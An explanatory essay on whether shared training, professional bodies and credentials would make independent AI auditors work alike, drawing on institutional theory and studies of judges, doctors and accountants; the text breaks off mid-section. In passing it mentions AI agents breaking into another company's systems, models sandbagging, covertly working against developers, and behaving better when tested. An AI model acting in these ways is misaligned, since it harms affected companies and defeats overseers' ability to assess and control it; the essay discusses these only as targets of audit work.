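# Training, professional bodies and credentials as sources of uniform practice among independent AI auditors

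## What do AI auditors do, and what would it mean for them to practise alike?

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the practices of the company that develops it, against stated criteria. The auditor, who may be a person or a firm, reports a conclusion that regulators, customers, insurers or company boards can use. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding security holes in software, or how it behaves, such as whether it deceives its users. An auditor may use the results, but an evaluator can also publish them without giving a verdict. Audits and evaluations are both parts of assurance, which the British government defines as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of an AI system. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) adopt this definition in *Going pro?* and say that many people use "audit" and "assurance" as synonyms. They describe the field as fragmented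 and largely ad hoc.

An independent auditor is not part of the audited company and has no interest that would bias the conclusion. Payment by the company puts that independence in question. Groves and colleagues therefore reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company they review, and call those who do "second-party", though they concede that the distinction is often unclear in practice.

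AI auditors and evaluators have no common employer to tell them how to work. Accountants and doctors also lack one, yet they are thought to act much alike across different workplaces. The usual explanation is their shared training, professional bodies and credentials. Whether the same could happen among AI auditors depends partly on who they are and partly on what "alike" means.

### Who does the work

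Some of the work goes to firms with a background in accounting or security assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as data security, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, a security-assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Other firms specialise in AI audits. BABL AI, which Groves and colleagues cite, audits automated tools used in employment decisions.

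Non-profit evaluators, of which METR is the best known, concentrate on the most capable models, known as frontier models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit then investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they rated the agents' judgement well below that of human researchers.

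Governments run evaluation institutes too. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, as both were then called, published their first joint test of a model in November 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes tested the biological, cyber and software abilities of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tried to bypass its safeguards.

People in these organisations have different professional backgrounds. Desai writes that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who broadly agreed that the job requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed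 about how to apply those competencies and to what degree.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Until autumn 2026 a developer could treat outside audit as optional. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI). As Infosecurity Magazine summarises the text, each company should have four layers of control:

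- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, and it imposes no duty to publish. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may add some of these later.

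The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December (the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI), and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable that came out of the meeting. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

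Two of the six companies have named outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access, that the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also acting as evaluators, and that it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which also names METR, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. News coverage up to 6 December identifies no outside auditor for Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX, although any of them could have hired one without announcing it.

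It is also unclear whether these appointments are what the White House has in mind. The September text allows "an independent external auditor or evaluator", while the December statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), mentions only "an external auditor". OpenAI says that its four assessors support its commitments under the accord, but a team that tests one aspect of a model for a few months does a different job from a firm that gives an opinion on a company's whole system of controls. Desai complains that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. She has a commercial interest in qualification rules, but the text of the accord supports her complaint.

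### Method, threshold and conduct

Auditors could be alike in what they test and how (method), in what they count as a pass (threshold), or in how they handle conflicts of interest, access and publication (conduct). Auditors who are alike in one of these ways can still differ in the others.

AI auditors' methods currently vary widely, partly by design. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's outside testing as open-ended work in which teams "apply their own methods". The November appointments fit that description. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assignments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training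 by reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. All four count as "independent assessors", but a reader could not compare their findings as four opinions on one question, because each has a different assignment.

Auditors' methods also differ in how deeply they look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this depth. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at level one and regards levels three and four as not yet feasible. Without a label of this kind, readers can't tell whether "no serious problems found"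 follows two weeks with a public product or months inside the company.

Evaluators who run identical tests can still reach different verdicts if they apply different thresholds, and the accord doesn't set any. In the joint government test of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of the cyber tasks that the institutes rated as non-expert and 36% of those at apprentice level. Two evaluators could both get these figures and still disagree about whether 36% is tolerable in a public product.

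Auditors differ most visibly in how they conduct their work, and much of this variation comes from the client. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. The lowest tier carries out narrow investigations and needs the company's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluators may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and METR is in the highest. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, while Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that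 OpenAI has approved in advance.

METR has worked under different terms in different evaluations. At OpenAI, it has the access that the two sides have "agreed", and OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed several developers at once, the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Giving METR's staff common training would not have made those arrangements the same. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

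Evaluators have begun to ask for common standards of conduct. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, to accept no payment that depends on the findings, and to have the same access as highly privileged employees. They also want developers to bring in several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. Many of the people who do this work apparently want both common rules of conduct and a variety of methods.

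### Why agreement is not accuracy

Researchers who want to know whether practitioners judge alike usually give two of them the same cases and count how often they agree. Suppose two auditors examine the same 100 controls at an AI developer, a control being a safeguard such as a rule that two people must approve any copy of a model. Each auditor passes 70. Their judgements fall out like this:

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
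|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Auditor A fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 controls, the 60 that both pass and the 20 that both fail. Some of that is luck. Two people who passed 70% of controls at random would both pass a given control with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They would agree on 58 controls out of 100 without looking at any of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this part. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was available beyond chance:

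κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two auditors' kappa is about 0.5.

The correction for chance matters most when nearly every control passes, which is likely when the client has had time to prepare. If each auditor passes 95 of 100 controls, and they jointly pass 91 and jointly fail one, they agree on 92. This is higher than the earlier 80, but chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa falls to about 0.16. The auditors agree that most controls are fine but hardly agree on which ones are faulty, which is what an audit is meant to find out.

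Kappa does not measure whether the controls work. Suppose 25 of the 60 controls that both auditors in the first pair passed are broken, and the auditors missed this because they read the written procedure without trying to get round the controls. Kappa is still 0.52. If both then take the same course, with a checklist that also stops at the written procedure, and come to agree on all 100 controls, kappa rises to 1 but the 25 broken controls still pass. Shared training can remove differences between auditors while leaving a shared error in place, or spread the error to auditors who did not make it before.

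Accuracy can be measured only if someone knows the right answer. In a proficiency test, practitioners examine the same case, and the tester already knows what is wrong with it. For AI auditors, the case might be a model in which the tester has planted a hidden fault. The arrangements at OpenAI allow neither agreement nor accuracy to be measured. The four assessors have different assignments, so they make no common judgements to compare, and nobody knows the right answers in advance.

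### Certified, accredited, registered, licensed

A credential is any formal sign that someone has met a requirement. Credentials differ in who holds them and in what happens to people without them.

Certification, as Groves and colleagues use the word, recognises a person's competence, usually after training and an examination. Companies also certify products and systems. AIUC's certificate for AI agents is an example, and it is not evidence of what any individual auditor knows. Accreditation applies to organisations, and involves an official body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assessing whether a firm is competent to audit, test or certify. A firm can therefore be accredited even if the auditors it sends out are uncertified, and vice versa.

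Registration puts an auditor on an official list, from which a regulator can later remove them. What this shows about the auditor depends on the list's entry requirements. Only licensing keeps out untrained competitors, because the law forbids anyone who has not met a standard of competence from doing the work. Where certification is voluntary, a developer that dislikes certified auditors' methods can hire someone else. The accord requires none of the four.

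Any of these schemes also needs an agreed account of who the auditor is, which the research literature seldom provides. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on system integration audits, which examine how an AI model works together with the software, people and other systems around it. Only 26 of the documents (44.8%) use the term "auditor", and those that do usually leave out the auditor's position, qualifications and skills. In 65.5% of the documents, several roles share the auditing, with an average of three roles per document, which leaves unclear who leads and who is responsible for the result. Developers of the audited system take part in the auditing in 46.6%. The documents also differ over what an audit should assess, and Davis and colleagues counted 33 separate qualities, from accuracy and fairness to trust.

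The review gives a limited picture of current practice. Davis and colleagues searched the literature in November 2024, well before the accord, and about four-fifths of what they found consists of journal and conference papers. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. Commercial firms may define their auditors' roles carefully in engagement letters that scholars don't see. It is also uncertain how consistently the reviewers screened documents. They report 82% agreement on the first 50, with no correction for chance. The search kept only 58 of more than 4,000 documents, so two people who rejected nearly all of them would have agreed most of the time.

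## How do training and professional membership align people who work for different employers?

The standard explanation of why people with different employers act alike began with DiMaggio and Powell (1983), who asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* why organisations in the same line of work look so similar. They argued that organisations in a new field take a variety of approaches but grow alike once the field has settled, even as each tries to improve itself. They attributed this process, which they called isomorphism, more to the state and the professions than to market competition, and argued that it could occur without evidence that the shared practice worked better than the ones it replaced. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the paper became the most cited in its journal's history.

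### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

DiMaggio and Powell traced isomorphism to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from organisations that others depend on, above all the state, but it need not take the form of law. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) gives the example of a supplier that must be certified to an international standard before a customer will buy from it. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. An organisation that doesn't know what will work copies one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, and DiMaggio and Powell called its result normative isomorphism. An AI audit firm might test models for deception because a regulator demands it (coercive), because METR does it (mimetic), or because its staff learnt in training that a competent auditor always does (normative).

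Professions exert this pressure through universities and professional schools, which teach future staff what counts as proper work, and through associations, which then carry new ideas from one employer to another. This produces what DiMaggio and Powell call a "pool of almost interchangeable individuals", whose shared outlook can outweigh differences between their employers' traditions.

Selective hiring adds to the effect. If every firm recruits from the same few schools or from its competitors, the staff resemble one another before any on-the-job training. DiMaggio and Powell cited research on Wisconsin school superintendents whose backgrounds were so alike that further promotion among them looked random. Candidates also adapt before they are hired. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Powell's thinking was prompted partly by seeing students change into business clothes before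 job interviews. After hiring, workshops, in-service courses and trade magazines continue the process. DiMaggio and Powell expected on-the-job socialisation to be strongest for people hired despite not fitting the usual profile, such as women in stockbroking at the time.

Three of the paper's twelve hypotheses concern the professions. The first two are that an organisation will become more like others in its field the more it relies on academic credentials in choosing managers and staff, and the more its managers take part in trade and professional associations. The third is that the more professionalised a field is, the more its organisations will change towards a common form. The paper proposes measuring professionalisation by how universally employers require credentials, how robust the graduate programmes are and how active the associations are. On this reasoning, AI auditing should still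 be varied, because the White House Accord requires no credential of anybody. It is varied, but it is also young and lightly regulated, so its variety is weak evidence for the theory.

These hypotheses concern organisations, and organisations may resemble each other even when their staff work differently. In a 1987 study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review, John Meyer and colleagues found more similarity in the upper levels of American school administration than in the lower levels, which were closer to the teaching. Audit firms could likewise adopt the same job titles, manuals and report templates while their auditors went on testing in different ways.

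### What each channel carries

Normative pressure on individual auditors can be divided into four channels: training, membership, credentials and written standards. Each conveys something different, and a field can have any of them without the others.

Training gives people a shared vocabulary and a stock of cases. A teacher shows students a fault, names it and explains what an auditor should do about it. When the students later meet something similar, they recognise it and ask the same next question. For example, when a model scores poorly on a test of dangerous abilities, an auditor who has studied cases of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, will check for hidden abilities. An auditor who doesn't know about sandbagging will record the low score without checking.

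Training aligns people only so far as their teachers agree with each other. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that Barbara Levitt and Clifford Nass compared college textbooks in 1989 and found the content more uniform in physics, a mature field, than in sociology. AI auditing is far less settled than physics. The documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed don't even agree on what an audit should assess, so two courses with the same name could easily teach students to audit differently.

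Members of a professional body learn what their peers do and worry about what those peers will think of them. An auditor who hears at a meeting that others now refuse to give an opinion without seeing a developer's access logs learns that she can refuse too, and perhaps how to explain it to a client. She may also expect those colleagues to read her next report. What she learns can affect all her work, but worry about her colleagues' opinion matters only where they can see what she did, and the accord does not require anyone to publish. Learning what peers do can also lower standards, for example if she hears that everyone else stopped asking for the logs last year.

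A credential filters who enters, so it can produce uniform practice among its holders even if the course behind it teaches them nothing. If, for example, 90% of certified auditors try to get round a control instead of just reading the written procedure, and only 50% of uncertified auditors do, the certificate appears to make a difference of 40 percentage points. But if 80% of the certified auditors already worked this way before they enrolled, the course accounts for only about 10 of those points, and the other 30 reflect who applied and who passed.

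A client who wants consistent audits may not care whether a credential trains auditors or only filters them. A government deciding whether to pay for training should care, because filtering identifies good auditors but doesn't produce more of them. Filtering can also serve a commercial purpose. The encyclopedia entry *Professionals and Professionalization* summarises the sociologist Magali Larson's argument that professional associations try to control the market for their members' services by limiting competition from uncertified practitioners. An association with that motive might test candidates on what its members happen to know, whether or not the work requires it.

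Written standards set defaults, so auditors have to explain only their departures from them. If a standard calls for a sample of 25 log entries, an auditor who samples 10 must explain why. Standards can also apply to people who never took the course or joined the professional body, and they can set a numerical threshold, which a lecturer can only recommend.

A firm can adopt training and membership requirements on paper to gain legitimacy while carrying on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that the theory also predicts that such firms will avoid close inspection, so the firms whose practice differs most from their manuals may be the hardest to study.

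Firms that change their practice in response to a standard may still not become alike. In a 2009 study of British public organisations, also covered in Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review, Rachel Ashworth and colleagues found high compliance with outside pressures but much less convergence on a common practice. In a hypothetical case, three audit firms that spend 10, 20 and 60 hours trying to defeat a control might all double their hours when a standard calls for more testing. All three would have complied, but the gap between the top and bottom firms would have grown from 50 hours to 100.

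### Competing professions and communities of belief

The sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) examines what happens when several professions want the same work, which DiMaggio and Powell say little about. Abbott called a profession's control over a kind of work its jurisdiction. Professions claim jurisdiction before the public, in law and in the workplace. They compete mainly through abstract knowledge, which lets them redefine a problem as their own. Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis (classifying the problem), inference (reasoning about it) and treatment (acting on it).

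Suppose an AI customer-service agent has been granting refunds it should not. An accountant may diagnose a weak internal control and recommend that a person approve large refunds. A machine-learning researcher may diagnose a training fault and recommend retraining the model, while a lawyer may start by asking what the company now owes its customers. Each could still reach the same conclusion as others in the same profession.

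If Abbott is right, stronger professions could make AI auditing less uniform as a whole. Accountants and researchers would each agree more among themselves, while the two groups stayed as far apart as before or moved further apart. DiMaggio and Powell's hypothesis about professionalised fields suggests that stronger professions would make auditing more uniform. Abbott also gives a reason to expect that professions will write credentials partly to distinguish themselves from their rivals.

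In these contests, one profession may win the work outright, take charge of the other, as doctors did with nurses, or divide the work with it. The joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC looks like a division. A law that reserved the work for one profession would give that profession a large advantage, which is one reason accountants' place in AI audit law matters.

Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, also doubts that convergence is the norm. He points out that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed it mattered more than divergence, but that their paper's influence has left a one-sided picture. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac found in 1996 that American college programmes had become less alike as their field matured.

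People can also act alike without sharing a profession. Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use. Its members may come from different disciplines and countries, but they share certain values, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for deciding which claims are valid, and a policy project. Governments turn to such networks when they face technical uncertainty, as they did over damage to the ozone layer. Members who gain positions in ministries and international secretariats can build their views into routine policy.

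Haas's account implies that evaluators can work alike without sharing a credential or association, and that holding the same certificate doesn't guarantee that they will. Of two evaluators who trained together, one who believes that models recognise tests and behave better in them will distrust a clean result and want to look inside the model, while one who doesn't believe it will accept the result. The people who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter share a policy project, but they may not be a community by Haas's definition, which also requires that they accept the same evidence that a model is safe.

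Haas also predicted that governments would adopt the community's policies where and when officials listened to its members. The studies in the journal issue therefore compared policymakers in one country over time, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. He conceded that political power limits what experts achieve. In John Ikenberry's contribution, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later researchers had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and examined single cases. Studying single cases makes it hard to tell what would have happened without the experts.

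### Other reasons for similar practice

Steven Kelman compared workplace-safety regulation in Sweden and the United States and found it surprisingly similar, given the countries' different politics. In *Professional values and government outputs* (Nextgov, 2014), he attributes the similarity to the regulators, most of whom were safety and health experts trained to put protection first. He concluded that this training could outweigh ideology.

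DiMaggio and Powell would expect this, as would Haas. But a circular saw is equally dangerous in both countries, so competent people with no common training might have arrived at similar rules. One country could also have borrowed from the other. Comparing two countries cannot settle which explanation is correct.

AI auditors pose the same problem. If they all start to run the same test, the reason may be that a law requires it or that a well-known evaluator has published its method. Many of them may have started out at the same firm. They may also use the same testing software with its default settings, so that they all give the model ten attempts at each task.

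Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Introduction*, observe that sociologists of the professions, at least until recently, relatively neglected organisations and said little about the distinctive role of employers. Law seldom settles practice by itself. Lauren Edelman's 1992 study of American employment-equity law, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite, found that organisations had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. Where professionals inside those organisations interpret the law, coercive and normative pressure combine. DiMaggio and Powell themselves said that their three types of pressure are not always distinct in practice.

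Researchers have done little to distinguish the three pressures from one another. In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999), Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein studied how other scholars had used the 1983 paper. They found 26 articles that tried to measure at least one of the pressures, and only two that covered all three. Imitation got by far the most attention.

This imbalance weakens the evidence for imitation as well as for the influence of the professions. Researchers typically test whether an organisation is more likely to adopt a practice after many of its peers have. But the peers may employ graduates of the same schools or answer to the same funder, and a study that measures only the number of adopters will count the effects of these shared ties as imitation.

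Nearly two decades later, Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that only a minority of studies checked whether organisations had become more alike. Most assumed they had and studied how practices spread. Researchers also disagreed about what should become similar and how to measure it, so Boxenbaum and Jonsson concluded that it was still hard to determine how much empirical support the theory had.

For AI auditors, the explanations predict different observations:

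| Source of the similar practice | What a researcher should see |
|---|---|
| A common course | Graduates work alike at different firms, and differently from colleagues who took another course |
| Selective entry | Certified auditors already worked this way before they enrolled |
| Peers' judgement | Members take more care over work that other members will read than over confidential work |
| Law | Practice changes when the law takes effect, among members and non-members alike, and mostly where the law applies |
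| Imitation | Firms adopt a leader's method after it becomes visible, whatever training their staff have |
| The employer | Auditors switch to a new firm's practice soon after they join |
| Common tools | Practice changes among all users when the software's default settings change |

Auditors who change firms are the most useful people to observe, but they may choose a firm that already works as they do, and a habit that survives the move could come from the old employer instead of the course. A better test would use a course with more applicants than places. The organisers could assign places by lottery and, a year later, give the same prepared case to the applicants who got a place and those who didn't. Any difference between the two groups beyond chance would be due to the course, since everyone had applied and the lottery alone decided who got in.

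### One auditor at two firms

Hanna, a hypothetical software tester, takes a six-month course in AI auditing. One case she studies concerns a developer whose rule says that two people must approve any copy of a model. The written procedure has no flaws, but an engineer can make a copy alone through an old backup tool. Hanna learns to call this a failure of operation rather than design, and to try breaking a rule herself before she passes the control meant to enforce it. She passes the exam, gets a certificate and joins a professional body.

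A newly certified auditor takes her first job at a firm that hires only people with the same certificate, so she and her colleagues use the same words for the same faults. The firm also gives her its own report template, a testing program, a rule that a control passes if no more than one log entry in 25 is irregular, and a budget of two weeks per client. Trying to defeat every control takes three weeks, so she starts to skip that test for controls that look sound.

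*Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, offers some precedent for this. It describes a study of managers whose attitudes moved towards those of the faculty while they took a course at MIT. Within a year of graduation, most of these changes had reversed considerably. The study was about attitudes rather than working habits, and the managers, unlike Hanna, had no professional body to remind them of what they had learnt. At a meeting of her professional body, Hanna hears about a member who passed a control after checking only the paperwork, a month before someone got past it. She goes back to testing controls by trying to get round them, at least those that protect the model itself.

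Two years later she moves to a rival. She leaves behind her old firm's template, testing program and pass mark, which allowed one failure in 25. Her new firm allows none. She keeps her vocabulary, her stock of cases and her habit of trying the forbidden thing. She also remains a member of the professional body, whose conflict-of-interest rules still bar her from auditing a company whose shares she owns. Her certificate got her the interview, but it added no habits beyond those she learned on the course. If a published standard had set the pass mark, she would have found the same figure at both firms, even without training.

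Hanna's new colleagues may also learn things from her that no professional body taught. In a 2009 study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe, Mary Still and David Strang found that an elite bank trying to learn from other companies tended to copy highly prestigious firms and those from which it had recruited executives. If Hanna's new firm adopts her old firm's report template because she liked it, the two firms will look more alike, and a researcher who compared only their reports could easily attribute the similarity to the course.

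## Does the evidence show that training and credentials change how people work?

The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week course for American judges that began in 1976, provides one of the better tests of whether training changes how people work. From its second class until the late 1980s, it had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied. Admission somewhat resembled a lottery, because whether a judge attended one year or the next depended partly on how quickly she had replied. Business and conservative foundations paid for much of the course, and its lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including many whom Democratic presidents had appointed.

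### What training changes

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) uses a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. For example, if new attenders went from voting against a government agency in 40% of cases to 60%, while their colleagues went from 40% to 44% over the same years, the researchers would attribute 16 percentage points (20 − 4) to the course. Courts assign most cases at random, so trained judges were not simply hearing different kinds of cases. The data cover about 200,000 appeal cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards.

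After the course, appeal judges voted against labour and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often, and trial judges sent convicted defendants to prison about 6 points more often. Appeal judges also used more of the language of economics in their opinions, though this effect disappeared in the long run. Judges may even have absorbed particular lessons. Friedman used to open his lectures with the case for legalising recreational drugs, and the prison rate rose by only 4 points for drug offences, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 8 points for other crimes.

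These estimates are large but uncertain. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes on agencies had begun to shift before they attended, so Ash and colleagues cannot rule out that some judges signed up because they were already becoming more conservative. The result on agencies also does not hold when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year. The comparison leaves out judges who never attended, who might have reacted differently. Ash and colleagues also cannot attribute the whole effect to the two weeks of lectures, because the organisers kept sending judges material and inviting them to further events.

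Even if the estimates are right, they show that judges' work changed, not that it became more uniform. In the example above, the two groups of judges start at the same rate and end 16 points apart. A course that half of a profession takes can make the profession less uniform, unless those who take it began further from the norm or pass on what they learned. Ash and colleagues reported in a 2017 draft that judges who sat with trained colleagues picked up their economic language, but in the final paper they found little evidence that the course affected colleagues at all.

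Doctors train for far longer than two weeks, and the effects seem to last longer too. American doctors finish their training with a residency, several years of supervised work in a hospital or clinic. Candice Chen and colleagues asked whether doctors who did their residency in regions where medical care is expensive later practised more expensively. According to the American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns*, they studied 2,851 primary care doctors and the 491,948 patients those doctors treated under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

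George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014) reports that doctors trained in higher-spending regions spent $1,847 more per patient than those trained in lower-spending regions. Adjusting for differences among patients, doctors and communities reduced the gap to about $522, or 7%. Among doctors within seven years of finishing residency, the gap was $2,434, or 29%. The study found no significant gap among those who had finished 16 to 19 years earlier.

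The results suggest that training leaves a strong habit that fades over about 15 years, but the researchers compared doctors at different stages of their careers and did not follow the same doctors over time. The oldest group trained in the 1990s, when teaching in high-spending and low-spending regions may have differed less. Residents also have some choice over where they train, and a doctor who likes to order tests may prefer a hospital that orders many. The best evidence that spending doesn't depend only on where doctors work now comes from those working in high-spending regions. Doctors there who had also trained in a high-spending region spent $9,482 per patient a year, nearly $2,000 more than colleagues who had trained in low-spending regions.

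Factory auditors are closer to AI auditors than judges or doctors are. They are private inspectors who check suppliers' factories against a code of conduct, and are paid by either the supplier or its customer. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what affects the number of violations these auditors record. A later summary by the same researchers (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) gives the sample as nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams recorded fewer violations when they had less training or less experience, when all their members were men, and when they had been to the factory before. They also recorded fewer when the supplier paid, which is a matter of incentives rather than training.

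So the number of violations in a report depended on who inspected the factory as well as on conditions there. Nobody had an independent count of the true violations, so it is harder to tell which auditors were right. Better-trained auditors may notice more, or they may count smaller lapses that others let pass. Auditing firms may also send their best people where they expect trouble, which would exaggerate the effect of training unless the researchers fully allowed for it. Still, auditors have little reason to invent violations, so the most likely explanation is that the less trained teams missed some.

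### What happens when people change workplace

Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, tested whether cardiologists' habits are fixed by training or determined by their workplace. A cardiologist who moved to another region would go on treating patients as before if training fixed her habits, but would soon treat them exactly as her new colleagues did if the workplace determined everything.

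After a heart attack, a cardiologist can start with drugs and wait, or order an early cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find the blockage. Doctors have long disagreed about which is better, and practice varies by region. On average, 43% of patients had a catheterisation within two days, and the rate was 10 percentage points higher in a region at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. Molitor used Medicare records from 1998 to 2012 to follow 19,945 cardiologists, of whom 3,089 moved to another region.

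Suppose a cardiologist moves from a region where 40% of patients have the early procedure to one where 50% do. On Molitor's main estimate, her rate rises by two-thirds of the difference, to about 47%, within a year of the move and then stays there. Cardiologists who moved late in their careers changed about as much as those who moved early. Before moving, those heading for high-use regions had treated patients much as their colleagues did, which suggests that they had not simply chosen places that suited their habits. In a revised abstract, Molitor concludes that the environment explains 60 to 80% of the differences between regions.

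Equipment does not seem to be the main reason doctors changed, although a hospital without the right equipment can't offer the procedure. In the study, 89% of patients went to hospitals with a catheterisation laboratory, and the results barely changed when Molitor looked at those patients alone. Doctors who moved to less intensive regions also changed less than those who moved to more intensive ones, which is the opposite of what should have happened if missing equipment had forced the change. Colleagues, hospital routines and financial and legal incentives remain possible explanations, and the study cannot separate them.

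The estimate may overstate how much the cardiologists themselves changed. Molitor attributed each patient's treatment to the first cardiologist who saw them, even if someone else made the later decisions. If a newcomer wanted to wait and a colleague sent the patient for the procedure anyway, the newcomer would appear in the data to have adapted.

*Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* (Weng, Van Parys and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that doctors' own judgement changes too. It followed 2,714 newly certified internists, doctors who specialise in adult medicine, who moved to another region after residency. The more intensively doctors in the new region used health care, the worse the newcomers' ability to practise appropriately conservative care was a decade later, compared with their ability at the end of residency. A hospital's routines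 alone could not explain a decline in the doctors' ability, but the region may not have caused all of it, because the doctors chose where to move.

Molitor's results and those of Chen and colleagues are compatible on the main point, since a doctor who keeps a third of her old habits will still differ from her new colleagues, but they are harder to reconcile on timing. Molitor found one quick change and then none, while Chen and colleagues found a gap that was smaller among doctors with longer careers. The type of work may help explain the difference. A cardiologist treats a heart attack with a team, so new colleagues can influence her on the first day. A primary care doctor often decides alone whether to order another scan, and may take years to notice that others wouldn't.

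### House rules in accounting

The large American accounting firms apply the same auditing and accounting standards, but those standards leave room for judgement, so each firm writes its own rules for applying them. Finance directors have told researchers that questions they once settled with a local audit partner now go to the firm's national office. *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe, 2014) examines whether these firm-specific rules affect clients' accounts.

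They looked at accruals, the accounting entries that make up the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it received. For example, a company records an accrual when it books a sale before the customer pays. Accruals depend on judgement, so an auditor's influence should show in them. The researchers formed 2,471,917 pairs of American companies in the same industry and year from 1987 to 2011, and measured how much the accruals in each pair differed as a share of the companies' assets. They then compared pairs that shared a Big 4 auditor (one of the four largest accounting firms or their predecessors) with pairs audited by two different Big 4 firms.

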